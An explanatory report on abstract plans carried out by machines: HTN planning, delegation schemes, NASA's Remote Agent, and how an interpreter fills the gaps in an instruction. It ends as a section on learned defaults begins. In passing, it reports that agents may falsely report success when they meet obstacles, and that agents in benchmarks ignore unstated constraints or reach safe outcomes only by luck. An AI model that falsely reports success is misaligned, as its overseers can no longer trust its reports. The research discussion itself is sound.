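# Abstract plans carried out by machines: why their course is hard to predict, and how a system should explain the choices it filled in

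## Background: plans, large tasks and the program that fills in the steps

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that choose and order actions to reach a goal. People usually give such a program an *abstract plan*, meaning an instruction or plan that names goals or large tasks and leaves the program to work out the steps. Researchers have built such programs since the mid-1970s, mostly for small worlds that a specialist had described in advance. Agents built on language models now take the same sort of instruction in ordinary English and carry it out on real files and websites.

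The *user* is the person who gives the instruction and is responsible for the result. The *interpreter* turns the instruction into actions. It can be a planning program, a program that executes plans, a language-model agent or a human subordinate. Spelling out less saves the user work and gives the interpreter more freedom, but that freedom also makes the interpreter's behaviour hard to predict.

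### States, actions, goals and plans

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. The lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) use a toy world in which one robot, r1, carries containers between three loading docks. A state lists a value for everything that can change. For example, in one state r1 is at dock d2 and holds container c1, and container c2 is at d2. An *action* changes the state. Its preconditions must hold beforehand, and its effects hold afterwards. The action move(r1, d2, d1) requires that the robot be at d2 and that the two docks be adjacent, and its effect is that the robot is at d1.

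Nau writes γ(s, a) for the state that results from performing action a in state s. Where the preconditions fail, γ has no value and the robot cannot perform the action. A *plan*, in this formal sense, is a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩, and a planner predicts its result by chaining:

γ(s₀, a₁) = s₁, γ(s₁, a₂) = s₂, …, γ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) = sₙ

A *goal* is a condition on states, such as "container c1 is at dock d1". Many states can satisfy it, and a plan solves the problem if its last state sₙ is one of them.

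If robot r1 starts at d2 carrying container c1, the two-step plan ⟨move(r1, d2, d1), put(r1, c1, d1)⟩ is a solution. A three-step plan in which the robot puts the container down and then drives to d3 is also a solution. The goal specifies only where the container ends up, so two correct plans can end in different states.

For that reason, this report distinguishes between a plan's course and its outcome. The *course* is the exact sequence of actions the interpreter carries out, and the *outcome* is the state of the world when the plan ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction for software agents. An agent may finish with the sentence "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

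All this assumes a world with a single actor, full information and no outside events. According to Nau's slides, most real environments violate these assumptions, but the resulting prediction errors are tolerable as long as they are infrequent and have no severe consequences.

### Large tasks and the methods that break them up

People plan a house move by splitting it into large pieces, then splitting those into smaller ones. A *hierarchical task network*, or HTN, gives a planning program the same structure. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the idea to a 1975 planner named NOAH and describes the parts shared by the planners descended from it. A *primitive task* is an action that can be executed directly, with preconditions and effects as above. A *compound task* is a large task that can't be executed directly. A *method* pairs a compound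 task with a task network, which is a set of smaller tasks and the constraints on them, such as that one must come before another.

The planner starts from an initial state and an initial task network. It picks a compound task, replaces it with the smaller tasks from one of that task's methods, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. This process is called *refinement*. The result is a solution if those actions can run in order from the initial state. In Georgievski and Aiello's running example, delivering a box to another city takes six actions: load the truck, drive, unload the truck, load the plane, fly, unload the plane.

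Whether an action counts as directly executable depends on the level of the plan. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, describe a management system inspired by the port of Bremen, which services six million cars a year. The plan for the whole operation has six abstract actions: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treatment, delivery. A person can write that plan by hand, and it never changes. All the difficulty is in carrying it out. "Store" is a single action in the top plan, but one level down it is a sizeable task. The system has to register the car and get it moved, and the storage area it picked may turn out to be unavailable.

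Planners leave out detail on purpose. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) gives the example of taking a book from a shelf. A person planning to do this considers which shelf the book is on, whether it is within reach and whether a hand is free, but considers whether there is room for the fingers beside the book only when reaching for it. According to the textbook, planners omit such details because detailed models are hard to write, require information the planner does not yet have, and make the search very slow. An interpreter therefore still has details to decide after planning ends.

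The same textbook formally defines an "abstract plan" as a sequence of actions, any of which may be abstract. An abstract action has a precondition and an effect. The effect is much like a goal, since it must be true when the task finishes, and any applicable method that guarantees it will do. For one well-behaved class of problems, the textbook gives an algorithm that chooses arbitrarily among the qualifying methods and still always finds a solution. The user then gets a correct result, but there is no reason why the program used one method rather than another.

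A large task is an activity to accomplish, while a goal is a condition to bring about. Bercher, Höller and colleagues draw this distinction in *User-Centered Planning* and build a hybrid planner that accepts both at once. Its solutions must refine the tasks that the user gave and also satisfy the goal condition at the end. Everyday instructions usually combine tasks and goals in this way.

People have to write the methods, and *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) lists the time this takes among the drawbacks of HTN planning. The methods also contain much of the solution to the planning problem. Georgievski and Aiello report that the organisers of the International Planning Competition in 2000 disqualified SHOP, an HTN planner, because badly written domain knowledge had led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems. A dispute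 followed over whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating at all, which was in effect a dispute about how much of the plan a human had already made.

Methods can also restrict what a planner does. Ghallab and colleagues point out that if a shuttle bus is supposed to follow a certain route, the author can write methods that produce only that route, even where other roads lead to the same stop. The planner will then report failure rather than take a detour. A *constraint* is a limit of this kind on how the interpreter may reach a goal, such as a forbidden action or a required approval.

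### The interpreter and the gaps it fills

Golog, a programming language for robots and other agents, shows unusually clearly how the programmer and the system divide the work. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes how the programmer may write only a sketch of a program and the system fills in the specifics. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) gives the two extremes. The program a₁; …; aₙ lists every action and leaves the system nothing to choose. The program "**while** ¬φ **do** πa" means "as long as the condition φ does not hold, pick some action and do it", so it specifies only the goal. Golog is most useful between these extremes, where the programmer fixes some of the steps and the system searches for the others.

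A *gap* is anything the interpreter must settle in order to act that the instruction leaves open. In an HTN, a gap appears wherever a compound task has more than one applicable method, or wherever a task has a blank (which truck? which dock?) that several objects could fill. A *filled-in choice* is the option the interpreter picks to fill a gap when at least one other option would also have fit the instruction. For example, an instruction to move a box by truck does not specify that loading comes before driving. The interpreter has to get the order right, but no other order would work, so the user has little to gain from hearing about it. If several trucks would have worked, the interpreter's pick is a filled-in choice, and telling the user about it is more useful.

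A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts through tools in a repeated loop. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and supplies its *context*, the text the model receives at each step. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far. If the model's output includes a tool call, for instance to read a file or run a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The harness condenses the conversation when it grows too long. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer with no tool call.

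*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) also requires a harness to contain at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as a limit or a check in ordinary code. This condition addresses the risk that an agent will falsely report success when it meets an obstacle. The definition is stricter than most people who use the word would insist on, but its emphasis on independent controls is sensible.

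Strictly speaking, the interpreter is the model and the harness together. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists among the harness's jobs deciding which tools the model may call, where the system stores its working state, and when execution may stop. The harness therefore fills some gaps in the instruction before the model reads it. If the harness offers no tool for deleting files, the agent will not delete any with its tools, and the model has no part in that decision. Unlike an HTN planner, such an agent also needs no library of methods written for the task. This saves a great deal of labour, but it leaves users without a list in which to look up what the interpreter might do.

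### An invented example: archiving last year's files

In this invented example, a user tells an agent in 2026 to "archive last year's project files and free space on the shared drive". Archiving is a task, while free space is a condition that should hold at the end. The instruction leaves four choices open, and any combination of the answers below would fit its wording.

| Gap | Answers that fit the instruction | Answer in the worked plan |
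|---|---|---|
| How to select the files | last-modified date; creation date; folder name; closed-project status | last-modified date |
| Where to copy them | archive server; cloud storage; external disk | archive server |
| Whether to compress them | yes; no | yes |
| How to remove the originals | at once; after checking the copy; by way of a 30-day holding folder | after checking the copy |

A real drive would raise further questions (what if a colleague has one of the files open?), but four are enough to work with.

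The answers lead to different results. Suppose a project named Riverside began in October 2025 and is still running, with its files in a folder named "2025 Riverside". If the interpreter selects files by folder name, it takes the whole project, including last week's drafts. If it goes by last-modified date, it takes only the files that nobody has changed since New Year. If it goes by creation date, it takes everything created in the first three months, even a budget that someone edits daily. If it selects only closed projects, it leaves Riverside where it is. Moving files to the holding folder frees no space for thirty days, because that folder is also on the shared drive, but it is the only option that gives colleagues that time to object.

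The refinement starts from a single compound task, "archive and free space", and runs as follows.

1. A method splits the task into three smaller ones: select the files, copy them, remove the originals. The order is a constraint of the method. It is no filled-in choice, because nobody can copy files that are already gone.
2. "Select the files" has four methods. The interpreter takes the one that goes by last-modified date, which yields two actions: read the dates, then list the files whose date falls in 2025.
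3. "Copy them" has a blank for the destination, with three possible values. The interpreter fills in the archive server.
4. "Copy them" also has two methods, with and without compression. The interpreter takes compression, so the task becomes two actions: pack the files, then send the package.
5. "Remove the originals" has three methods. The interpreter takes the one that checks the copy first, which yields a comparison and a deletion.

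No compound task remains, and the complete plan is this:

1. Read the last-modified date of every project file on the shared drive.
2. Write a list, L, of the files whose date falls in 2025.
3. Pack copies of the files on L into one compressed file, outside the shared drive.
4. Send the compressed file to the archive server.
5. Unpack it there and compare every file with its original.
6. Delete the files on L from the shared drive.

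The precondition for step 6 is that step 5 found no differences. If the user had added the constraint "delete nothing until a checked copy exists", it would have ruled out the table's option of deleting at once but still allowed this plan. The constraint would not have kept Riverside's untouched files from last autumn on the drive. They are on L and will be gone by the time anyone on the project looks for them.

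The user typed twelve words and got six steps that rest on four decisions the user didn't make. Writing out all four in advance would have been safer, but it would have used up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The user wants to give a short instruction and still know what will happen. How far can the user have both, and what does the interpreter have to tell the user when that isn't possible?

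## What an abstract instruction leaves open

A user who tells an agent to "free 200 gigabytes on the shared drive" leaves the agent to choose how. If the user instead says "delete the Riverside folder", the method is settled but the amount of space freed is not, and it may be almost none if the folder is nearly empty. Christopher Miller, who designs ways for people to command uncrewed military vehicles, made a list of such differences.

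### Five ways to delegate

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* starts from how people have long delegated work to each other. It lists five ways to delegate and attaches a duty to each. The five ways appear below, with what each leaves to the subordinate.

| What the supervisor gives | What the subordinate still decides | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: a state of the world to bring about | Every action | Achieve it by any available means, or report inability |
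| A full or partial plan: a series of actions | The details inside each action, and any missing actions | Follow the plan whatever its outcome, or report inability |
| Things to avoid: forbidden actions or states | Everything outside the ban | Avoid them if possible, report if not |
| Things to include: required actions or states | Everything around the required items | Achieve or perform them if possible, report if not |
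| Priorities: a "policy" that gives values to states and actions | Which actions to take, and how to trade one value against another | Get as much value as possible under the policy |

Supervisors can combine these. The archiving instruction pairs a one-step plan with a goal. An agent that uses the 30-day holding folder completes the plan a month before it reaches the goal.

Priorities suit a supervisor who has no single end state in mind, or who must give orders long before the situation arises. Miller's example is a system that allocates bandwidth on a battlefield communications network. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but 0.8 if a reconnaissance task needs the information from a particular satellite for a particular division. The system checks these statements from the most specific to the most general and gives each request the value from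 the first one that matches. A controller then uses the values to allocate bandwidth, so the commander influences every request without deciding on each one individually.

All the duties to report in Miller's list concern failure. A subordinate who can't reach the goal or respect a ban must say so, but one who succeeds doesn't have to report, however many choices were involved. The list includes no duty to report on priorities. By this standard, the archiving agent could delete Riverside's autumn files and would only have to tell the user "done". Miller does let the supervisor demand a check-in before particular actions, and the planner he helped build shows its user more than the list requires.

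### Playbook

*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes a prototype for planning missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. The planner is called Playbook, after the book of rehearsed moves, or "plays", that a sports team keeps.

The operator first chooses one of three mission types, such as "airfield denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. Playbook's hierarchical task network divides that mission into a flight in, an attack and a flight out, with an optional attack on air defences. For this mission, the operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by clicking on a map.

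After that the operator can press "Finish Plan", and the planner settles everything else, including which aircraft to use, whether they fly in together or dispersed, and whether to attack the air defences. It chooses the plan that scores best on its use of resources among those that respect the operator's choices. If no plan does, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board, it reports that. The mission type and four items make five selections, which Miller says are enough in extreme cases for a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can go down a level and choose the formation or limit the altitude on take-off before handing the plan over.

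Playbook then displays the planner's decisions, and the operator can retract choices. This is already more than a report of failure.

Miller and colleagues write that they frequently make a human set values the software could have chosen for itself, including the target, which is one of the four required items. So the designers decided beforehand which gaps a person must fill and which the planner may fill. An operator can't forget the target, because Playbook won't finish a plan without one. But somebody has to sort the gaps this way for every mission type, and the prototype has three. Miller calls the work a proof of concept, and had not yet run rigorous trials of whether operators perform better with it.

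### The backplane

A play is a short label for a wide range of behaviour. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" from American football. Many players run as far up the field as they can, and the quarterback, who directs the attack, throws one of them a long pass. The label leaves open how many players run, how they dodge and who gets the ball. But it excludes a running play, even one that would gain as much ground, because nobody would recognise that as a Hail Mary.

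No football captain tells the team not to shoot the defenders, though it might work, and rule books generally don't mention guns. The players and captain share the rules of their society as well as those of the game. Miller calls this shared stock of rules, conventions, priorities and expectations the *backplane*. Every instruction depends on it, and a subordinate checks the instruction against it.

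The backplane keeps instructions short and also helps when they stop working. A quarterback who can't get a Hail Mary pass away may run with the ball instead. The play is no longer a Hail Mary, but everyone on the team knows that the point was to gain ground. Sometimes the backplane should lead the subordinate to question an order. Miller wants the subordinate to check with the supervisor before carrying out an order that would probably destroy the aircraft. A play that would run an aircraft down to "bingo" fuel, the level at which it has to turn for home, should also raise a warning before anyone starts it.

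Writing all this down would take a lot of effort. Miller points out that, taken to the extreme, instructing becomes programming, and the author has to foresee every contingency and every way of failing. Even unlimited effort would not be enough, because some of the information doesn't exist yet. Miller and colleagues imagine a complete mission plan with entries such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16. Nobody can know that the aircraft will need that setting until a fraction of a second before it does. The only fully specified missions they find in practice are records of missions already flown. A list of prohibitions also has no natural end, since someone who prohibits guns and then adds knives still hasn't covered dogs.

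Some machines have had parts of a backplane for years. Miller mentions uncrewed aircraft that fly to a set point when they lose the control signal, and the fail-safes of refineries and nuclear power plants. Language models have learned much more of it from human writing, but users can't look up which parts. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that users expect but never state. In one example, someone at a medical appointment asks an agent to "Turn on Do Not Disturb." An agent that silences every call does what the request says, but may block calls from the person's emergency contacts.

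Miller admits that the backplane brings back some of the uncertainty that delegation was supposed to remove. The supervisor has to presume that the subordinate shares the same backplane, and can be wrong. He writes that in any moderately complex system, explicit instructions and unstated rules will interact in ways that may surprise the supervisor.

### Abstraction, ambiguity, omission and randomness

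The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) calls an expression ambiguous only when it has more than one meaning, though people often use the word for any loose instruction. "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "I am going to visit one of my sisters", said by someone with three, isn't ambiguous, because its meaning is clear even though it doesn't specify which sister.

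Like the sentence about the sisters, the abstract instruction "Deliver the box by truck" has one meaning, which many deliveries satisfy. When an instruction is ambiguous, the user normally meant one reading and would reject the other. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, gives the example of "finalize", which can mean saving a document or sending it. A user who doesn't care which truck delivers the box may care very much whether the document has been sent.

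The archiving instruction is both ambiguous and abstract. It is ambiguous because "last year's project files" can mean project files that date from last year or the files of last year's projects, and the two readings give different lists for the unfinished Riverside project. The first reading is also abstract, because it doesn't specify whether the date of creation or of last change counts. The table of gaps put both questions in one row, "How to select the files", because the interpreter has to settle both to produce one list.

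An *omission* is something that the interpreter needs from the user but the instruction leaves out. It has little to do with how abstract the instruction is. A recipe with twenty exact steps has an omission if it never gives the oven temperature, while "Use any truck you like" is abstract but complete. An order for an airfield-denial mission has an omission if it doesn't give a target, however long the rest of the order is.

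Any randomness in how an instruction is carried out comes from the interpreter or the world, not from the instruction. A robot can drop a box even when its instruction is exact. If an instruction doesn't specify which truck to use, the planner may pick one at random, or it may always take the truck with the lowest number. A user who hasn't been told that rule may still fail to predict the choice.

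### Granted discretion and unnoticed omissions

When an instruction is silent on a point, the user may not mind how the interpreter settles it. That is *granted discretion*, and it is what makes delegation worth the trouble. Or the user may have thought the answer too obvious to mention, as the captain does with guns, and be relying on the backplane. Or the user never thought of the point and would have ruled out some of the answers if anyone had raised it. That is an *unnoticed omission*. (A user may also overlook a point and turn out not to mind. Then nothing is lost, and the interpreter can treat the gap as granted.)

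Miller describes delegation as a contract in which the supervisor promises not to blame a subordinate who stays "within the space I have delegated". He adds that the subordinate is not responsible for detecting a badly expressed intention, though doing so may help. This arrangement is fair in football, where the captain knows the plays and roughly what each one allows. It is harder to defend when a user types an ordinary English sentence and has never seen a list of what it permits, because the user can hardly grant discretion over questions they don't know exist.

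The four gaps in the archiving example come out differently:

- **Compression** looks like granted discretion. A compressed archive takes a little longer to open, and few users would want a say in it.
- **The destination** depends on the organisation. If everybody there uses the archive server, the answer was too obvious to mention. If a client's contract forbids cloud storage and the user forgot about it, the same silence hides an omission.
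- **Removing the originals** follows from the wish for free space, and most users would take it for granted that the agent checks the copy before deleting anything. The holding folder is less clear. A user who needs the space today would reject it, and a user who had remembered that colleagues share the drive might have insisted on it.
- **Selecting the files** is the unnoticed omission. The user was probably picturing a row of dead projects. Riverside didn't come to mind, and "last year's project files" felt like a complete description.

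The interpreter could have sorted only some of the gaps this way from the instruction alone. If the user had written "any server will do", the text would have granted discretion explicitly. When the user doesn't mention a choice, the text isn't enough. Suppose two users type the same twelve words. One has no running projects and doesn't care how the agent selects the files, while the other has forgotten Riverside. The gap is granted discretion for the first user and an omission for the second, so no method that uses only the text can classify it correctly for both.

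The interpreter therefore needs context as well as the words. The encyclopedia's example is an order of filet mignon, which doesn't specify cooked or raw. A customer who gets it raw will complain in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together fail to determine which actions the user intended, so the same request can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another.

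The archiving agent's context includes the drive, so it could list the files in all four ways and compare the results. If every project on the drive had begun and ended last year, the lists would be nearly the same and the choice would hardly matter. Here the lists differ on Riverside. The comparison shows where a wrong guess would cause serious problems, though not what the user wants.

A finished task is poor evidence that the agent noticed a gap in its instructions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete tasks, missing or ambiguous constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73 points. A harmless result is not much better evidence. *AgentAbstain* reports five cases with verbs like "finalize" in which no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. When a model happened to choose the less risky reading,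 the paper calls this "safety-by-luck".

### How often officers matched their commander's intent

Military officers ought to be good at interpreting abstract instructions because they share training, vocabulary and rules. US Army orders also include a statement of the commander's intent to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. To show why subordinates need this guidance, *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) cites a 1987 field study of people working with an expert system, in which the correct way to solve the problem departed from the prepared procedure in 78% of cases.

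Lawrence Shattuck, of the US Military Academy, and David Woods, of Ohio State University, tested how well statements of intent work. Four active-duty Army battalions took part, each represented by its commander and four company commanders. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above and used it to write his own, which included a statement of intent. The company commanders turned these into orders for their companies and explained them to their battalion commander before anything went wrong.

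An investigator then read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the company could not carry out its assigned mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to handle both. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do. The company commanders were filmed thinking aloud as they worked through the same surprises, and the battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each decision matched his intent.

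Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes. In 17 of them (53%), the battalion commanders judged that the company commander's decision matched what they wanted. Shattuck and Woods exclude six of these, which leaves 11 matches (34%). In three of the six, the company commander had stayed in place because he misread the situation, and staying happened to be what his superior wanted. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

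The three coincidences should not count as successes, for the same reason that safety by luck doesn't count as understanding. The other three cases are debatable. They are failures if the question is whether a subordinate will do what the commander would have done. But a commander who grants discretion expects some decisions to differ from his own, and he was content with these. Counting them as successes gives 14 of 32, or 44%, which is arguably the better measure of how often the subordinates used their discretion acceptably and for the right reasons.

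The company commanders who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent, and they saw that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. The others generally didn't mention the intent. Some held to the assigned mission although events nearby had put the larger aim in danger, and some would not act without more information. In some instances a battalion commander and his subordinate understood a standard military term differently. The company commanders had served under their superiors for between a week and 21 months, and the results showed no link with the length of service.

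The study shows that wide gaps in understanding can remain even between people who share training, have an explicit statement of purpose and have gone over the plan together. The briefing back let each battalion commander correct his subordinate's plan, but not test what the subordinate would do in a situation that neither of them had thought to discuss. The study is small, and its surprises were designed to break the plan, so the 34% figure does not measure how often officers misunderstand everyday orders. The study did not test language-model agents, so it gives no rate for them.

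## How the interpreter fills the gaps

Shattuck and Woods could separate lucky matches from real ones because the company commanders had thought aloud on film. A user who gets a finished archive from a machine has no such recording, and the archive doesn't show how the machine filled each gap. To see that, the user needs a *trace*, an inspectable record of how the interpreter made its choices.

The quality of the trace depends largely on how the interpreter fills gaps. It can search through alternatives someone wrote down, guess the user's purpose, put off a choice until it has more information, or do whatever was usual in the text it learned from.

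### Search

When a large task has several methods, an HTN planner needs a way to choose one. PANDA, the planner that Bercher and colleagues describe, refines the user's tasks one change at a time. It can also put two steps in order or add a *causal link*, which records that one step produces a condition that a later step needs. In a finished plan, every precondition has a causal link, and no other step can undo a linked condition before it is needed.

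At most points PANDA could change the plan in several ways. To choose, it uses a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that estimates how many more changes or actions each candidate plan needs. It needs a rule like this because no algorithm can solve every HTN problem, and even quite restricted versions are very hard. But although the heuristic is there to save computing time, it also determines how the choices the user left open are filled in.

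The simplest rule is to try the methods in the order their author wrote them. Suppose the library for the archiving example lists four methods for "select the files" in this order: closed-project status, last-modified date, creation date, folder name. The search might run as follows.

1. The planner tries closed-project status. This method's precondition is that a register of closed projects exists. There isn't one, so the method fails.
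2. It tries last-modified date. The drive stores those dates, so the planner accepts this method.
3. It tries the archive server as the destination. The server has enough room, so the planner accepts that too.
4. It settles compression and removal in the same way, finds no further problem and returns the plan.

The planner never checks creation dates or folder names. If the author had listed folder name second, the same instruction on the same drive would have archived last week's Riverside drafts.

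When a choice leads to a dead end, the planner *backtracks* by undoing a choice and trying another. The simplest version undoes the most recent choice first. Suppose the archive server has too little room for the files on the list. The planner goes back to its choice of destination and picks cloud storage instead. A shorter list might have fitted on the server, but the planner would change how it selects files only after every destination had failed. The user gets cloud storage because selecting files happened to come before copying them, even though a client's contract may forbid cloud storage.

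Other planners compare several complete plans and keep the one that scores best on some measure, so the result depends on the measure. Suppose the rule based on last-modified dates selects 300 gigabytes, the one based on creation dates selects 350 and the one based on folder names selects 400. A planner that copies as little as possible uses last-modified dates. One that frees as much space as possible uses folder names, as does one that minimises the number of actions, if it can list the folders in one action but needs two to read and compare dates. All of these aims are sensible, and the instruction doesn't specify which one to use.

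Bercher and colleagues mention that users can influence the result by stating *soft goals*, which the planner tries to satisfy but may give up. "Leave running projects alone if possible" would protect Riverside, but a user who has forgotten Riverside has no reason to write it.

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues described its design before launch in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (1998). The program's planner looks for flaws in an unfinished plan, such as an observation not yet scheduled. Rules written by the developers give each flaw a priority. The planner repairs one flaw at a time, backtracks when it meets a contradiction, and returns the first plan that has no flaws left. One plan with 156 separate periods of activity or waiting took 649 search steps, about a third of which did not contribute to the final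 plan.

Muscettola and colleagues separated the model, which describes what the spacecraft can do and what its operating rules forbid, from the heuristics, which only guide the search. They object to HTN planning partly because it tends to mix the two. Keeping them separate makes a trace more useful, because an engineer can tell which features of the plan are filled-in choices. For example, the model requires the camera to point at an asteroid before photographing it, but if the spacecraft could have photographed either of two asteroids first, the planner used the heuristics to fill in the order.

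*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), NASA's own account of the flight, describes a simple graph of how deep the planner had got at each step of its search. On the first day, the graph showed the planner backtracking far more than it had in a ground test the day before, although conditions were supposed to be the same. The team eventually found that a file listing asteroids to observe was different on the spacecraft. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that the planner was therefore solving a slightly different problem from the one in the test. It still produced a correct plan, so without the graph the team might not have noticed the difference.

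PANDA's finished plans record which large task each action came from and which later step it supports. This is enough to show, for example, that an agent reads file dates in order to select files. The plans don't include the methods that the planner rejected or never reached. A planner that saves its search can also supply the rejected methods, along with the failed precondition or higher cost that ruled each one out.

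### Guessing the purpose

A search like PANDA's needs to be given the goal or task beforehand. Karen Myers, a planning researcher at SRI, worked on the case where the user has some steps in mind and the program has to infer their purpose. In *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (Myers 1997), the user supplies a *plan sketch*, an outline of parts of a plan in which some parts can be much more detailed than others. Myers let users supply sketches because most planning research aimed at full automation, while users in many fields wanted a say in the plan.

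Myers's program completes a sketch in two stages. It first works out sets of goals the user may have had in mind. This reasoning is *abductive*, which means it goes from the evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it, as a doctor goes from symptoms to an illness. The program then refines the plan for those goals, keeping what the user sketched. Myers built a prototype on top of an HTN planner and applied it to planning for crises.

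A user's plan might have two steps, "book the village hall for Saturday" and "order forty chairs". Either a wedding or a public lecture would explain both steps. The program could add a caterer if it assumes a wedding, or a projector if it assumes a lecture. If the user then adds "print a seating plan", a lecture becomes a poor explanation.

A guess about a plan's purpose fills many gaps at once. The wrong truck still delivers the box, but someone who mistakes a lecture for a wedding will get the food, the room layout and the invitations wrong. A wrong guess about purpose is also unusually easy to correct. The program has to work out the goals before it completes the plan, so it could show them to the user at that point, and a user who reads "purpose: wedding" can quickly object. This doesn't work when the purpose has only shaped the developer's choice of a cost function, because the program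 then has no stated purpose to show.

The program can only recognise purposes that its planning knowledge covers. *PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) describes a later tool with a library of templates for standard procedures and earlier cases. Users can pick a template themselves, which leaves less to guess, but they have to know the library well enough to find the right one.

A sketch may also have no legal completion. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003), in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, note that earlier work assumed every sketch had at least one, and they develop a way to interpret and repair sketches that have none. A program that assumes the user made no mistakes may settle on an unlikely purpose because the sketch works under no other. For example, someone who orders forty chairs for a hall that holds thirty is more likely to have misjudged the hall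 than to have planned an event with ten chairs outside.

### Deferral

Some gaps are easier to fill later. Ghallab and colleagues describe a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra. The traveller plans the flight to Sydney in advance but leaves open where to have lunch at Milan airport and how to get from the terminal in Sydney to the bus. In Milan, the traveller has no time for lunch anyway. The researchers suggest that a plan can stay partial as long as possible mistakes would cause less trouble than the modelling, information gathering and planning needed to avoid them. By that standard, the traveller can leave lunch undecided but has to plan the flight in advance.

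Remote Agent was designed to defer choices. Ground staff normally control a spacecraft with a detailed list of commands and times. In the experiment, they instead gave Remote Agent two goals: spend an hour a day on navigation, and run the engine for at most twelve hours. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to turn such goals into a plan. A second program, the *executive*, then carried out the plan.

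Muscettola and colleagues call the plan a "behavior envelope", meaning a set of possible behaviours from which the executive picks one during the flight. It works like this:

1. The planner gives each activity a range of permitted start and end times, and records how these depend on one another.
2. When an activity is due, the executive picks a start time within the range.
3. It recalculates the ranges of the activities still to come.
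4. It breaks the activity into commands, using a method that suits the spacecraft's present state.
5. It checks the result. If a command fails, the executive tries another method or asks a diagnosis program for the cheapest repair. If nothing works, it drops the plan, puts the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requests a new plan.

Invented numbers make the recalculation clearer. Let s₁ be the minute when a turn starts and s₂ the minute when the camera starts taking pictures. The plan allows

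0 ≤ s₁ ≤ 10, 5 ≤ s₂ ≤ 20, and 5 ≤ s₂ − s₁ ≤ 15.

If the executive starts the turn at minute 8, the pictures must start between minutes 13 and 23. The plan also requires them to start by minute 20, so the remaining range is 13 ≤ s₂ ≤ 20. The start time of 8 and the range that begins at 13 result from what the executive did and were never in the plan.

The engine involved even more uncertainty because nobody could predict how long it would take to start. The thrust from each period of running was therefore unknown, as was the number of periods the spacecraft would need. In the design of Muscettola and colleagues, the planner therefore schedules periods that may not be needed. The executive tracks the total thrust so far and skips the remaining periods once there is enough.

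The executive's methods also contain conditions. Bernard and colleagues print the code for reaching a given level of thrust. If the engine is on standby, the executive sets the level, waits for confirmation and switches the steering system to a different mode. If the engine is already running, the executive only changes the level. In any other state it reports failure. The developers wrote all three branches, but which one the executive takes depends on the state of the engine.

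The main argument for this flexibility is that rigid plans break too easily. Muscettola and colleagues give the example of a flight past a comet. If the plan fails during the encounter and the spacecraft goes into standby, the comet will be out of sight before a new plan is ready, and the mission will lose all those observations.

Reconstructing a deferred choice requires a record of the circumstances as well as the plan. Remote Agent sent an average of ten bits per second to the ground, reporting each activity as it took place, the current diagnosis of each device, and the planner's progress. A display called ExecView used these messages to follow the plan. Because each message could be understood only in light of earlier ones and ExecView couldn't handle gaps, it tracked the plan's progress incorrectly when messages were lost during the flight.

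The trace helped on the second day, when the executive failed to stop the engine as it should have. The messages indicated that the plan was stuck but that Remote Agent was otherwise working normally. The team used low-level commands to get more information, stopped the experiment, and had found the cause by late afternoon. Two processes inside the executive were each waiting for the other. Tiny differences in timing determined which process went first, and the order that made them block each other hadn't occurred once in thousands of chances on the ground. This was a bug, and no one had meant to leave the executive a choice about stopping the engine, but knowing the plan and the code had not been enough to foresee the failure.

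The team ran a shorter scenario three days later and reported that the two runs together had met all the experiment's objectives. The developers were assessing their own work, and they had simulated the faults that Remote Agent was supposed to repair. The flight still shows that a program can make many small choices during execution and leave engineers enough information to investigate one of them within a day.

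### Learned defaults

All these systems depend on methods, purposes or limits that people wrote down. A language model instead fills gaps with what was usual in its training. For example, a model asked to explain some code may begin with a short summary nobody asked for. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often such defaults match what people want.

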